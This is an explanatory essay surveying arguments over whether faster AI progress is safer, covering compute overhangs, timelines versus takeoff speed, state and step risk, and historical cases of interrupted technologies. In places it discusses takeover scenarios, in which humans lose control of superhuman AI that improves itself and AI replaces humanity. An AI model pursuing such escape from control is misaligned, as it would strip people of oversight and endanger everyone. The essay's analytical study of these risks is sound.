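# Arguments that faster AI progress is safer than slower progress

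## What does it mean to say that faster AI progress is safer?

Some researchers, and some of the people who build advanced AI, think it could cause a catastrophe. People might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or somebody might use such systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people who take these dangers seriously have argued that faster progress makes a catastrophe less likely, even though the obvious response is to slow down. Their claim is easy to misread, partly because "faster" can mean two things.

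*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and do research on them. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time, along with the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A *timeline* is how long it will be until AI reaches a given level, such as matching human experts. *Takeoff* is the period that follows, in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years, and a fast one lasts months or less.

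Timelines and takeoff cover different periods, so a short timeline can go with either a fast or a slow takeoff. The durations below are invented to illustrate the four combinations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AI matches human experts in 3 years and takes 5 more to go far beyond them | AI matches human experts in 3 years and is far beyond them 6 months later |
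| **Long timeline** | AI matches human experts in 20 years and takes 5 more to go far beyond them | AI matches human experts in 20 years and is far beyond them 6 months later |

If human-level AI arrives early, the takeoff that follows might be slow. Developers who are already using nearly all the compute they can buy when it arrives will have to wait for new chips, data centers and power supplies to make further gains. But if chips have piled up for years by then, developers can expand at once. Compute that exists but that the strongest AI does not yet use is called a *compute overhang*, and the worry about it explains how someone can want AI sooner because they want the later stages to go slowly.

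### OpenAI's 2023 statement

The best-known version of this view comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, described the company's approach to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A note to the statement contains the same two-by-two table in words. Many at OpenAI, Altman wrote, considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant". He gave these reasons:

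- Shorter timelines seemed more amenable to coordination.
- They seemed more likely to lead to a slower takeoff, because less of a compute overhang would have built up.
- A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and more time to adapt to it.

Altman did not explain his point about coordination. A charitable reading is that in early 2023 only a handful of companies could build frontier models, all of them Western and most of them willing to acknowledge the risks. Only a few companies would have had to agree to slow down at a dangerous moment. Ten years later, there might be many more companies to persuade, in countries that distrust each other.

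A slow takeoff would be better after a long timeline than after a short one, since it would last just as many years, with more years to prepare beforehand. Altman's argument is consistent with this, but it depends on that combination being hard to get. It also depends on faster progress raising the odds of a slow takeoff enough to make up for the lost preparation time.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose going quickly means five years to human-level AI and then a three-year takeoff, while going slowly means ten years and then a six-month takeoff. Going quickly gives up five years of preparation and adds two and a half years of takeoff, which is safer only if a year during takeoff is worth more than two years before it. It might be, because during takeoff researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and legislators tend to act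 on dangers they can see. But although a company can shorten timelines by working harder, it can't simply choose the speed of takeoff, which depends heavily on how the technology turns out. A company that hurries could lose the preparation time and still get a fast takeoff.

OpenAI's 2023 position was closer to moving fast now to make a later slowdown possible than to moving as fast as possible at every stage. In the statement's main text, OpenAI called a slower takeoff easier to make safe and expected that leading projects would probably need to coordinate on slowing down "at critical junctures". It also predicted that even a transition that began slowly would move pretty quickly in its final stages.

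Some readers distrusted the argument from the start. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, suspected that Altman's statement rationalized what he wanted to do anyway, and thought that the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making coordination worse. The argument could be sound whatever Altman's motives. The complaint about coordination is more serious, because having only a few developers helps only if they use that advantage to reach agreements.

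### Four arguments for speed

Altman's note mixes several considerations together. The case for speed consists of four separate arguments, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

The overhang argument is that chip production continues while frontier AI development slows, so unused compute accumulates. When the slowdown ends, someone can use that compute to train a much stronger model. With steady progress, developers would use compute as it becomes available, which would keep each jump in capability small.

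Another argument is that faster progress gives earlier warning of problems. Weaker systems fail in smaller ways, so the sooner people build and use them, the sooner researchers and governments learn what goes wrong, while mistakes are still survivable. OpenAI used this argument in 2023 when it proposed deploying less powerful versions of the technology to avoid having only one chance to get things right.

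A third argument is that if only cautious developers slow down, less cautious ones will catch up and set the pace. A cautious developer that keeps its *lead* (the time a rival would need to reach its present level) can use some of that time for safety work. People make the same argument about countries.

Finally, speed might shorten a dangerous period. If the world is at risk for as long as it stays at a certain level of technology, moving through that level quickly reduces its exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that faster growth makes society rich enough sooner to give up more for safety.

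Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is the most formal support that any of the four has, but it is easy to read too much into it. Their 2024 version concerns an acceleration that is neutral between sectors, not one that pushes AI ahead of everything else. Even then, acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself contributes directly to the danger. Their 2025 version concludes that once any risky technology exists, stagnation is not perfectly safe, and the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. That rate could still be slower than today's.

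### State risk and step risk

Whether a dangerous period is worth shortening depends on how the danger arises. A *state risk* accumulates with the time spent in a situation. For example, a house with faulty wiring could catch fire on any night, so living there for two years is riskier than living there for one. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new situation, as when movers carry a piano down a flight of stairs. The danger depends on how well they carry it, and waiting a year doesn't make the job safer unless they use the time to find better straps.

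The distinction between state risks and step risks appears to originate with Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum. The entry's standard example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for one to happen. State risks give a reason to hurry toward whatever would end them, while step risks give no general reason either to hurry or to wait. The entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

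AI plausibly carries both step risks and state risks. Handing important decisions to a system smarter than any human is a step. A world in which many people can use AI to mount cyberattacks while defenses are still weak is a state, and each month in it brings another chance of disaster. If AI carried only step risks, the argument about shortening a dangerous period would have little force.

Some arithmetic makes the difference concrete. The *hazard rate* is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding it up over time gives the *cumulative risk*, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. Take a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year:

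H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12

probability = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113

That is about 11 percent, slightly below 12 percent because the risk in June matters only if the world gets through March.

If the dangerous period is cut to six months and the monthly rate stays the same, H falls to 0.06 and the probability to about 6 percent. If the period also ends in a step that adds 0.10 to H no matter when it comes, the total probability is about 20 percent with the twelve-month period and about 15 percent with the six-month one. Speed still lowers the total, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the step, and if six months less preparation makes the step more dangerous, the gain shrinks or disappears.

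### Safer, or worth the risk?

People who want faster AI often argue that speed is worth the risk, because delay means more deaths and less wealth, rather than that speed is safer. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) justifies acceleration largely by the faster medical progress and much greater prosperity he expects it to bring people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die of disease and aging in that decade.

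Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths from a decade of delay works out to nearly 100 million a year. One percentage point of extinction risk, applied to eight billion people, amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Counting only the lives of people now alive, a year of delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it reduces the risk by a little more than one percentage point. So even on Barnett's terms, the case for delay depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk.

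The count leaves out future generations, an omission Barnett defends. In an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that extinction would prevent more than 10^23 future human lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs the billions of lives that faster technology might save. Barnett replies that AI systems capable of destroying humanity would probably build a civilization of their own. Replacing humanity would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not leave the universe empty, as an asteroid strike might. He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a current policy over billions of years. Readers who think that a civilization of machines might have no conscious experience, and so no moral value, will find the first reply much weaker than he does.

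Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considers the question from the standpoint of people who already exist. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The argument can therefore favor development while granting that it may be catastrophic, just as a patient can choose an operation knowing that it may kill them.

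One way to tell the two claims apart is to ask whether each would give someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe a reason to want faster progress. The benefits that Barnett and Bostrom describe would not, but a smaller overhang or an earlier warning might. The subject here is the claim that faster progress lowers the risk of catastrophe.

The two sometimes appear together. Barnett also thinks that delay would barely reduce the danger, since airplanes, elevators and anesthesia became safer through wide use and repeated correction, not through pauses for abstract thought. That is a safety argument, related to the one about early warning. But it is a better argument against stopping than for speeding up because, as a commenter named titotal pointed out beneath Barnett's essay, people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly.

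### Where the dispute stands

In September 2026 the heads of leading laboratories asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing capability gains, but not halting them, so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman publicly agreed (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). President Trump objected that the United States had to stay ahead of China. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message of that day's White House meeting as to press ahead and let the companies police themselves.

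## Would slowing down store up computing power for a later jump?

Whether a slowdown would end in a jump depends on how much unused compute builds up and how quickly developers could put it to use. The question applies both to a complete halt and to the pacing that Amodei and Altman endorsed in September 2026.

### Where the argument came from

The idea of an overhang began as an explanation of how AI could arrive suddenly. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom supposed that chips keep getting cheaper while the software for human-like intelligence proves extremely hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, the world has enough cheap hardware to run enormous numbers of copies, and the AI population could quickly pass the human one. They called this a "computing overhang". Similarly, the World Wide Web spread quickly because homes and offices already had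 computers, and many had modems, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

The opposite can also happen. *Hardware overhang*, a short reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes a case where the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AI then costs a lot to run and stays rare for a while.

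Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, used the idea as a reason to want fewer chips. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding. He also thought it would make the takeoff faster and give small, possibly careless projects a better chance of catching up.

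A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier summary in the same series, objected that if cheap hardware helps, developers would presumably have used it already, along with every other easy improvement, on the way to human-level AI. Another commenter suggested that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that nothing works until someone finds it, but conceded that somebody would then have to explain why so much progress comes at once.

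A legal limit on training runs gets around this objection, because it gives developers a reason to leave useful chips unused. By 2023 supporters of short timelines were using the idea to argue for speed, along the lines of Altman's statement. They said that leading developers already use a large share of the compute they could put into their best models, so the overhang is small. A slowdown would let it grow, and developers would close it in a jump afterward. That jump would be more dangerous than the same progress spread over years, because developers hope to use each generation of models to help check the next, which is less likely to work if the next is far stronger. Governments would also have less time to react.

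The starting point is less certain than it sounds, because leading labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out, and could still expand by taking a larger share. But most of the disagreement is about whether developers could close a wider gap quickly.

### Unused chips and inefficient designs

People use "overhang" for two different things. One is compute that developers leave unused because of a rule. If a government caps the size of training runs, the overhang is the difference between the compute the cap permits and the compute developers could otherwise use. If the cap is removed, they can start using the rest.

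The other kind of overhang is the gap between the compute that the first human-level AI needs and what more efficient designs would need. It can exist even when no rule limits AI development and every chip is in use. The first human-level AI will probably be inefficient, and it may help researchers find better designs soon afterward. The same chips could then run many more copies, or a much stronger system.

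Suppose, for illustration, that an efficient design for human-level AI needs 1,000 chips to run. If human-level AI arrives when the largest cluster has 100,000 chips, that cluster can soon run 100 copies of the efficient version. If it arrives a decade later, when the largest cluster has 10 million chips, that cluster can soon run 10,000 copies. The clearest reason shorter timelines mean less of an overhang is that fewer chips exist when human-level AI arrives.

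But the effect on the second kind of overhang depends on why AI arrives early. A better algorithm might bring human-level AI while clusters are still small, whereas a company that gets there early by building a cluster ten times as large makes that overhang ten times larger.

### A two-year cap in numbers

The case for speed usually relies on compute that a rule leaves unused. As an invented example, suppose the largest feasible training run grows fourfold a year, and a government caps training runs at their present size for two years. At the end of that time, the largest feasible run would be 4 × 4 = 16 times the largest permitted one.

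Suppose the government then lifts the cap overnight and developers take six months to catch up. The feasible size grows fourfold a year, so it doubles again in that time. The largest training run therefore grows 16 × 2 = 32-fold in six months, instead of the usual twofold.

At that point, two and a half years after the cap began, developers are where they would have been without it. The last fourfold increase would have taken a year without the cap, but it takes about ten weeks with it if growth is steady during the catch-up. The cap therefore gives developers more time with weaker models and less with models just short of the dangerous ones, which is a bad trade if safety research goes best with the latter.

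The result depends heavily on chip production continuing as before, but a cap cuts demand for chips. If the largest feasible run grows only 1.5-fold a year during a two-year cap, the gap at the end is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold. If fourfold annual growth then resumes, the largest run grows 4.5-fold during the six months of catching up. After that, it is still about seven times smaller than it would have been without the cap, a difference equal to about 17 months of growth at fourfold a year.

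| | Feasible runs keep growing 4-fold a year | Growth falls to 1.5-fold a year during the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after two years | 16-fold | 2.25-fold |
| Growth in the six months after the cap | 32-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Lasting delay | None | About 17 months |

More compute doesn't bring a proportional gain in capability, either. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), total compute also grows fourfold a year, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, 16 times as much research compute makes progress only four times as fast, though that would still fit two years of progress into six months.

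A lab that slows down without stopping faces the same problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever the lab does, so a slower lab reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would have had at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that Bostrom and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warn about an overhang after a pause.

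### Would developers really catch up?

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the jump would require the limit on training to end suddenly or developers to find a way around it. Progress would then also have to largely return to where it would have been without the limit.

If the limit lasts and nobody can evade it, the unused compute doesn't matter. If the limit rises gradually, developers use the extra compute gradually. But a limit could end all at once if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a rival country's breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it. Evasion may also get easier with time, because monitoring every training run above a given size gets harder as the world's compute grows.

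The condition about catching up is harder to judge. At one extreme, a lab that can train freely again immediately jumps to where it would have been without the slowdown. At the other, it resumes at its old speed, so a two-year pause leaves it permanently two years behind and there is no jump. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't claim to know where.

One way to judge how quickly developers could catch up after a pause is to ask how good a model somebody could have built in 2018 with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If it would have been nearly as good, progress depends mainly on compute, and developers could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, developers in 2018 lacked something they learned over the next five years, and developers coming out of a pause would lack something too.

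After a pause, labs would lack some experience. A very large training run probably goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and they speed up research directly. A pause interrupts these feedback loops. AI Impacts therefore calls it "far too strong" to say that slowing down would be bad because it creates an overhang. Some ways of slowing down, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of research ideas, don't build up a stock of unused compute.

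The argument that a careful company would lose its lead by pausing is also in some tension with the argument that a pause would lead to a dangerous jump. If labs can quickly return to where they would have been, a careful company that pauses alone can regain much of its lost ground, provided that a rival hasn't done something irreversible in the meantime. If they can't, the company loses its lead, but there is less of a jump to fear. People who oppose a pause on both grounds have to assume a case in between, where labs would lose a good deal of ground and still jump dangerously.

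### What a pause does to demand

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay from August 2023, separates two claims that people often conflate. An overhang might make a pause less helpful than it looks, because faster progress afterwards would cancel some of the delay. Or it might make a pause harmful. The second claim needs much more support, because the harm from the overhang would have to outweigh the benefit of delaying dangerous systems.

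The essay's main objection is that a pause would weaken nearly everything that drives AI progress. Chipmakers would invest less in better chips and new factories, labs would spend less on research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so extra money couldn't compress it into a few weeks once the pause ended. A jump would be more likely if a pause held back only one input while everything else continued.

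Even a real overhang does little damage if developers use it up slowly. Suppose the takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause. If developers take two years to use up the overhang, safety researchers lose none of the time they would have had with very powerful models. If it takes three months, researchers lose 21 months, though the essay describes anything that fast as unlikely.

A commenter on the essay calculated a much more alarming jump after a three-year pause. Three new generations of Nvidia graphics chips, each four times as good as the last, would let the same money buy 64 times as much compute. Algorithms improve at least as fast as hardware, which gives another factor of 64, or 4,096 in all. If developers also become willing to spend twice as much each year, the total rises eightfold, to about 32,000.

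This figure is less frightening than it first looks. It amounts to 32-fold growth a year for three years, which on the commenter's assumptions would have happened without any pause. The danger comes entirely from squeezing that growth into a shorter time. The commenter also expected the pause only to cap the largest training runs, so labs could still put better algorithms into the models they train, and those gains would mostly arrive during the pause. Without them, the jump is 64 × 8 = 512-fold. Three generations of chips in three years is optimistic, since more than two years passed between Nvidia's 4090 and its 5090.

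Algorithms would probably keep improving under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past innovations had required, and found that limiting developers to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. Continued improvement would make the jump smaller when the cap ends, but the cap would also delay dangerous AI by less than one would expect from the size of the permitted training runs.

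The commenters argued more convincingly that demand for chips doesn't depend only on training new models. Nvidia sold graphics chips to video gamers long before anyone trained a large language model, and under a cap on training, companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers. Existing commitments would also keep chip research going for a few years. Another commenter, on an AI Impacts post, argued that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier development pauses.

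So the size of the overhang depends heavily on the kind of pause. One reader of the 2023 essay accepted its reasoning for a thorough pause in AI research, but thought that a pause limited to the largest models would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem. That seems broadly right, though the percentage is a guess. The narrower the limit, the more chips people will keep making for other purposes, and the more of those chips developers can redirect to training when the limit ends. Unfortunately, governments are most likely to adopt a narrow limit.

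### Using up the room to spend

One version of the argument doesn't depend on a rule or on idle chips. Developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs partly by spending much more each year, but spending can't outgrow the economy for long. Once a training run costs as much as the richest company or government will pay, further growth has to come mostly from compute getting cheaper, so it will be slower. The argument is that if developers reach that limit early, AI will be progressing more slowly by the time it becomes dangerous.

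Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, divides this into a "ramp-up" phase, when spending rises quickly, and a "ramped up" phase, when spending has reached its limit. He points out that the argument works only if dangerous AI needs so much compute that nobody can build it during the ramp-up.

To illustrate the condition, suppose a training run costs $1 billion today, nobody will ever pay more than $81 billion for one, and the compute that a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year. Spending could reach the limit in four years by tripling each year, or in two by growing ninefold each year. The table shows when dangerous AI arrives in each case and how long the preceding tenfold increase in compute takes.

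| | Spending triples each year | Spending grows ninefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI needs 500 times today's compute** | | |
| It arrives after | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| The last tenfold growth takes | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
| **Dangerous AI needs 100 times today's compute** | | |
| It arrives after | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
| The last tenfold growth takes | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

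The faster path is better if dangerous AI needs 500 times today's compute. Spending reaches its limit on both paths before dangerous AI arrives, so the arrival date is the same, but the faster path gives researchers an extra year with systems close to the dangerous level. If dangerous AI needs only 100 times today's compute, the faster path is worse, because dangerous AI arrives over a year earlier and progress just before it is also quicker.

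Nobody knows which case applies. Gloor thinks slowing down too late is the worse mistake, because it could be irrecoverable, while slowing down too early might still be fine. To oppose limits on this ground, a person would have to be confident that dangerous AI won't arrive during the ramp-up, or accept that the ramp-up might end in disaster and think that faster spending improves the other outcomes enough to make up for that risk. The ramp-up was still going on in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending.

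### How much time comes back?

Apart from spending, a speed-up now might use up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later. In a 2023 forum discussion, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would shorten the overall timeline by only about half a year. Progress depends partly on improving chips, training people for the field and building products, which all take time however impressive the models are. Better models speed up this work, but by less than a year.

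On this estimate, a one-year speed-up removes a year now and adds half a year later. It neither helps nor hurts if a year close to dangerous AI is as valuable as two years now. Christiano thought later time was considerably more valuable than earlier time, because when the danger is close, people invest more in safety and the research is more useful.

He still guessed that faster progress had been bad since around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and good on balance before that. He thought it had been less bad than it would seem to someone who ignored the time regained through slower progress later. He also thought it fairly likely that acceleration in 2023 would turn out to have been beneficial.

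The half-year figure is a judgment, and other assumptions give different answers. If capability grows at a constant exponential rate, jumping a year ahead brings every later milestone forward by a full year, and none of that year is regained later. Impressive models also attract investment, which could bring later milestones forward even more. In the worst case, an unclosed overhang might be the only thing delaying dangerous AI, and closing it early would bring the danger sooner.

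Gloor objects to the plan of going quickly now and saving the slowdown for the last stage before dangerous AI, when time is most valuable. Algorithms keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute, so a world that close to dangerous AI will eventually build it. Past a certain point, only an earlier slowdown could have provided more time. It's also hard to tell when the last stage has arrived.

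### When spending early makes the takeoff faster

Using up an overhang may only move it somewhere else. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides AI progress into the money spent on training, the compute each dollar buys, and the capability software gets out of each unit of compute. In the model, the takeoff begins when the combined effect of these three factors reaches a fixed level. If developers reach that level mainly by spending more, chips and software will have improved less beforehand, leaving more room for AI systems to improve them during the takeoff.

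Suppose the takeoff needs a millionfold improvement over today. If spending supplies a factor of 100, better chips and software have to supply the other factor of 10,000 beforehand. If spending supplies a factor of 10,000, they have to supply only a factor of 100, and any further improvements in chips and software are still available when AI starts improving itself.

Large clusters add to the problem because a lab can use the same chips to run copies of the finished AI system once training ends. In the model, spending a hundred times as much allows about ten times as many copies, and each copy can look for better software.

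Tripling the rate at which developers use up the room for more spending before the takeoff roughly doubles the takeoff's maximum speed, from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. The essay gives these numbers only as an illustration, and they are far too high to take literally. Most of the increase comes from the extra copies, since without them the maximum rises only from 25.5 to 28. Anyone who doubts that thousands of copies of one model would speed up research that much can therefore discount most of the result.

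The model supports slowing down only in some cases. If spending was going to reach its limit before the takeoff anyway, increasing it early doesn't make the takeoff faster and gives researchers longer with capable models, as in the 500-fold case above. A pause that held back software while spending and chips continued would make the takeoff faster. The model supports progress in software, preferably without larger clusters, rather than the general acceleration its author had expected to support.

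One commenter objected that the room for spending doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, so using it up sooner leaves it less time to grow. Another pointed out that technical limits determine the speed of a takeoff only if nobody controls it. Developers who had agreed to go slowly could go far more slowly than their chips allowed, and a pause might help secure such an agreement.

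### Yudkowsky and Soares's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the overhang argument altogether in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think racing ahead would be suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI care about what its developers intend.

Their first objection is that using all the available compute doesn't guarantee gradual change. An AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might be just smart enough to discover much better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterward there could be a thousand AIs, each smarter than a human and thinking thousands of times faster. A data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, so AI can probably become much more efficient.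 Also, if training takes far more compute than running the finished model, a large amount of hardware becomes available at once when training ends.

Supporters of speed can answer that fewer chips would at least mean fewer copies of an AI at first, and that new chip designs take time to manufacture. That's true, but a better algorithm can run on existing chips within days. The argument also works only for people who want AI to arrive while chips are scarce, not for companies trying to build it by buying more chips.

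Yudkowsky and Soares also call it practically a non sequitur to say that building smarter AIs sooner helps solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Soares has argued that some of the necessary work has to happen in sequence, so getting powerful models sooner can't speed it up. Supporters of the overhang argument would reply that experiments on powerful models are worth more than years of theory without them. But if lessons from weaker models don't carry over to dangerous ones, extra time with nearly dangerous models is worth much less, and smooth progress loses most of its advantage over a jump.

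Finally, they accuse Altman of using the argument as an excuse, since he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. Whatever his motives, worry about an overhang can be a reason to train on existing chips sooner, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason to make more. A larger stock of chips gives the first human-level AI more hardware to expand onto, even if developers never leave a chip idle.

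## Have overhangs appeared in other technologies, or as AI compute grew?

If unused inputs tend to cause jumps, other technologies should have jumped after long interruptions. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples and found none.

### Heninger's search

Many technologies depend heavily on one input that improves separately, as cars depend on engines and AI depends on chips. Heninger looked for cases where an outside event, such as a war or a new law, stopped progress in a technology while its main input kept improving. On a graph, an overhang would look like steady growth, then a flat stretch, then a burst of growth back to the old trend line. To count as an overhang, the burst also had to come from the improved input.

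He looked at several hundred graphs from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and from 21 case studies in an AI Impacts investigation of sudden technological progress. Most of the database's 135 entries cover the cost and production of a technology over time. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the prewar trend and soon stalled again. Few people had much at stake in the record, and Heninger suggests that if it had mattered more, somebody might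 have put a jet engine in a car sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

The graph that looks most like an overhang is for optical cables, but Heninger didn't count it because no war or law had held engineers back. Most new generations of cable needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a large improvement.

A reader later suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. Treaties limited warship construction until 1936 while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers rapidly during World War II. Counting a small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one, the reader calculated that the American carrier force grew about eightfold, from the equivalent of 7.3 full-sized carriers to 61.2.

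Heninger found something like an overhang in naval tonnage for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, sometimes off by a factor of ten. The blogger also pointed out that the United States would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan. Heninger kept his conclusion, which seems fair, since the war explains most of the growth without any stored-up potential.

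Alcohol is one of the few products that a government banned and then legalized again. Industrial methods improved during Prohibition, so American alcohol might have suddenly become cheaper when Prohibition ended in 1933. Heninger couldn't find usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it. This is weak evidence against an overhang, because drinking habits depend on more than price.

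Heninger used nuclear power to show how little people expect overhangs in other technologies. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules drove costs up. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, to 1960s levels. If costs instead fell to where the old trend would have put them by now, reactors would be about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the trend line rests on data from 1963 to 1966, and he doubts that costs would have followed it for long.

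Heninger gives some reasons why overhangs are so hard to find. One is that governments rarely lift a restriction completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and students. Investors may come back quickly when it ends, but rebuilding a workforce takes longer. Heninger therefore thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though he still considers an overhang plausible.

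Heninger's result is weaker than the hundreds of graphs make it sound. Very few of the graphs include a pause that had an external cause and then ended completely, so most of them can't be used to test the idea. He found good evidence that such pauses are rare, but he had only a handful of cases to show what happens after one.

### Is AI more like a racing car?

The main objection to using Heninger's cases came from a reader who commented on the AI Impacts post that AI progress, unlike progress in most technologies, may be limited mainly by compute. A pause in reactor design leaves engineers without a better reactor, but a pause in AI would leave developers with faster, cheaper chips that might improve their models as soon as they used them. Another reader said that AI researchers had often beaten records soon after new hardware let them try methods that older machines couldn't run.

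The land speed record supports the objection. It was the only case Heninger found where growth sped up after an outside interruption, and a car's top speed depends heavily on the power of its engine. But people who build record-breaking cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine makers had no reason to slow down when the record attempts stopped. AI may depend on chips as much as a racing car depends on its engine, but chipmakers also depend on AI, because AI developers are among the biggest customers for advanced chips.

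AI also needs a lot of its own research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains might be different for frontier models, since the experiments used tiny amounts of compute and only public methods. Still, a developer in 2019 with plenty of 2025 chips would have lacked both the data and the designs.

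### Altman's plans for more chips

In 2023 Altman said that one reason to prefer short timelines was that the overhang would be small. About a year later, news organizations reported that he was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's chip supply. In 2025 OpenAI made deals for compute worth up to $1.5 trillion, by one critic's count.

Critics called this inconsistent, and one of them used two thought experiments to explain why. Suppose everybody on Earth fell asleep for 20 years and then carried on where they had left off. Human-level AI would arrive 20 years later, but the takeoff would be just as fast. Now suppose the next century of scientific and economic progress happened overnight. Human-level AI would arrive very early, and the takeoff would take a day. So an earlier arrival doesn't in itself slow the takeoff. For the takeoff to be slow, something has to be scarce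 when human-level AI arrives, and people who worry about a compute overhang think it will be chips. They might reasonably want faster progress in everything else, but they have less reason than anyone to want more chips.

The best reply is that new chips are dangerous when they sit idle, but much less so when developers use them as they are made. An engineer who works on AI chips imagined a world in which investors ignore AI for 20 years while the price of compute halves every two and a half years. After those eight halvings, compute would be 256 times cheaper, and the $7 trillion project would cost about $27 billion. Somebody could then build a very powerful AI almost at once, with no experience of weaker ones. If developers expand gradually, they may find problems at each stage, before they have enough hardware to build a more dangerous AI. The engineer added that chips designed for today's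 models might be unable to run a very different and more powerful kind of AI.

But this compares a chip boom with a world that neglects AI altogether. OpenAI was going to build AI either way, and the critics asked whether it should also give the first human-level AI more chips to expand onto. The point about specialized chips helps only if that AI, or whatever it invents, is too different from today's models to run on them.

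Altman could have wanted chips for other good reasons, such as serving customers, and decided that these outweighed the overhang. If so, the chip plans don't refute his 2023 argument, but they suggest he gave it little weight.

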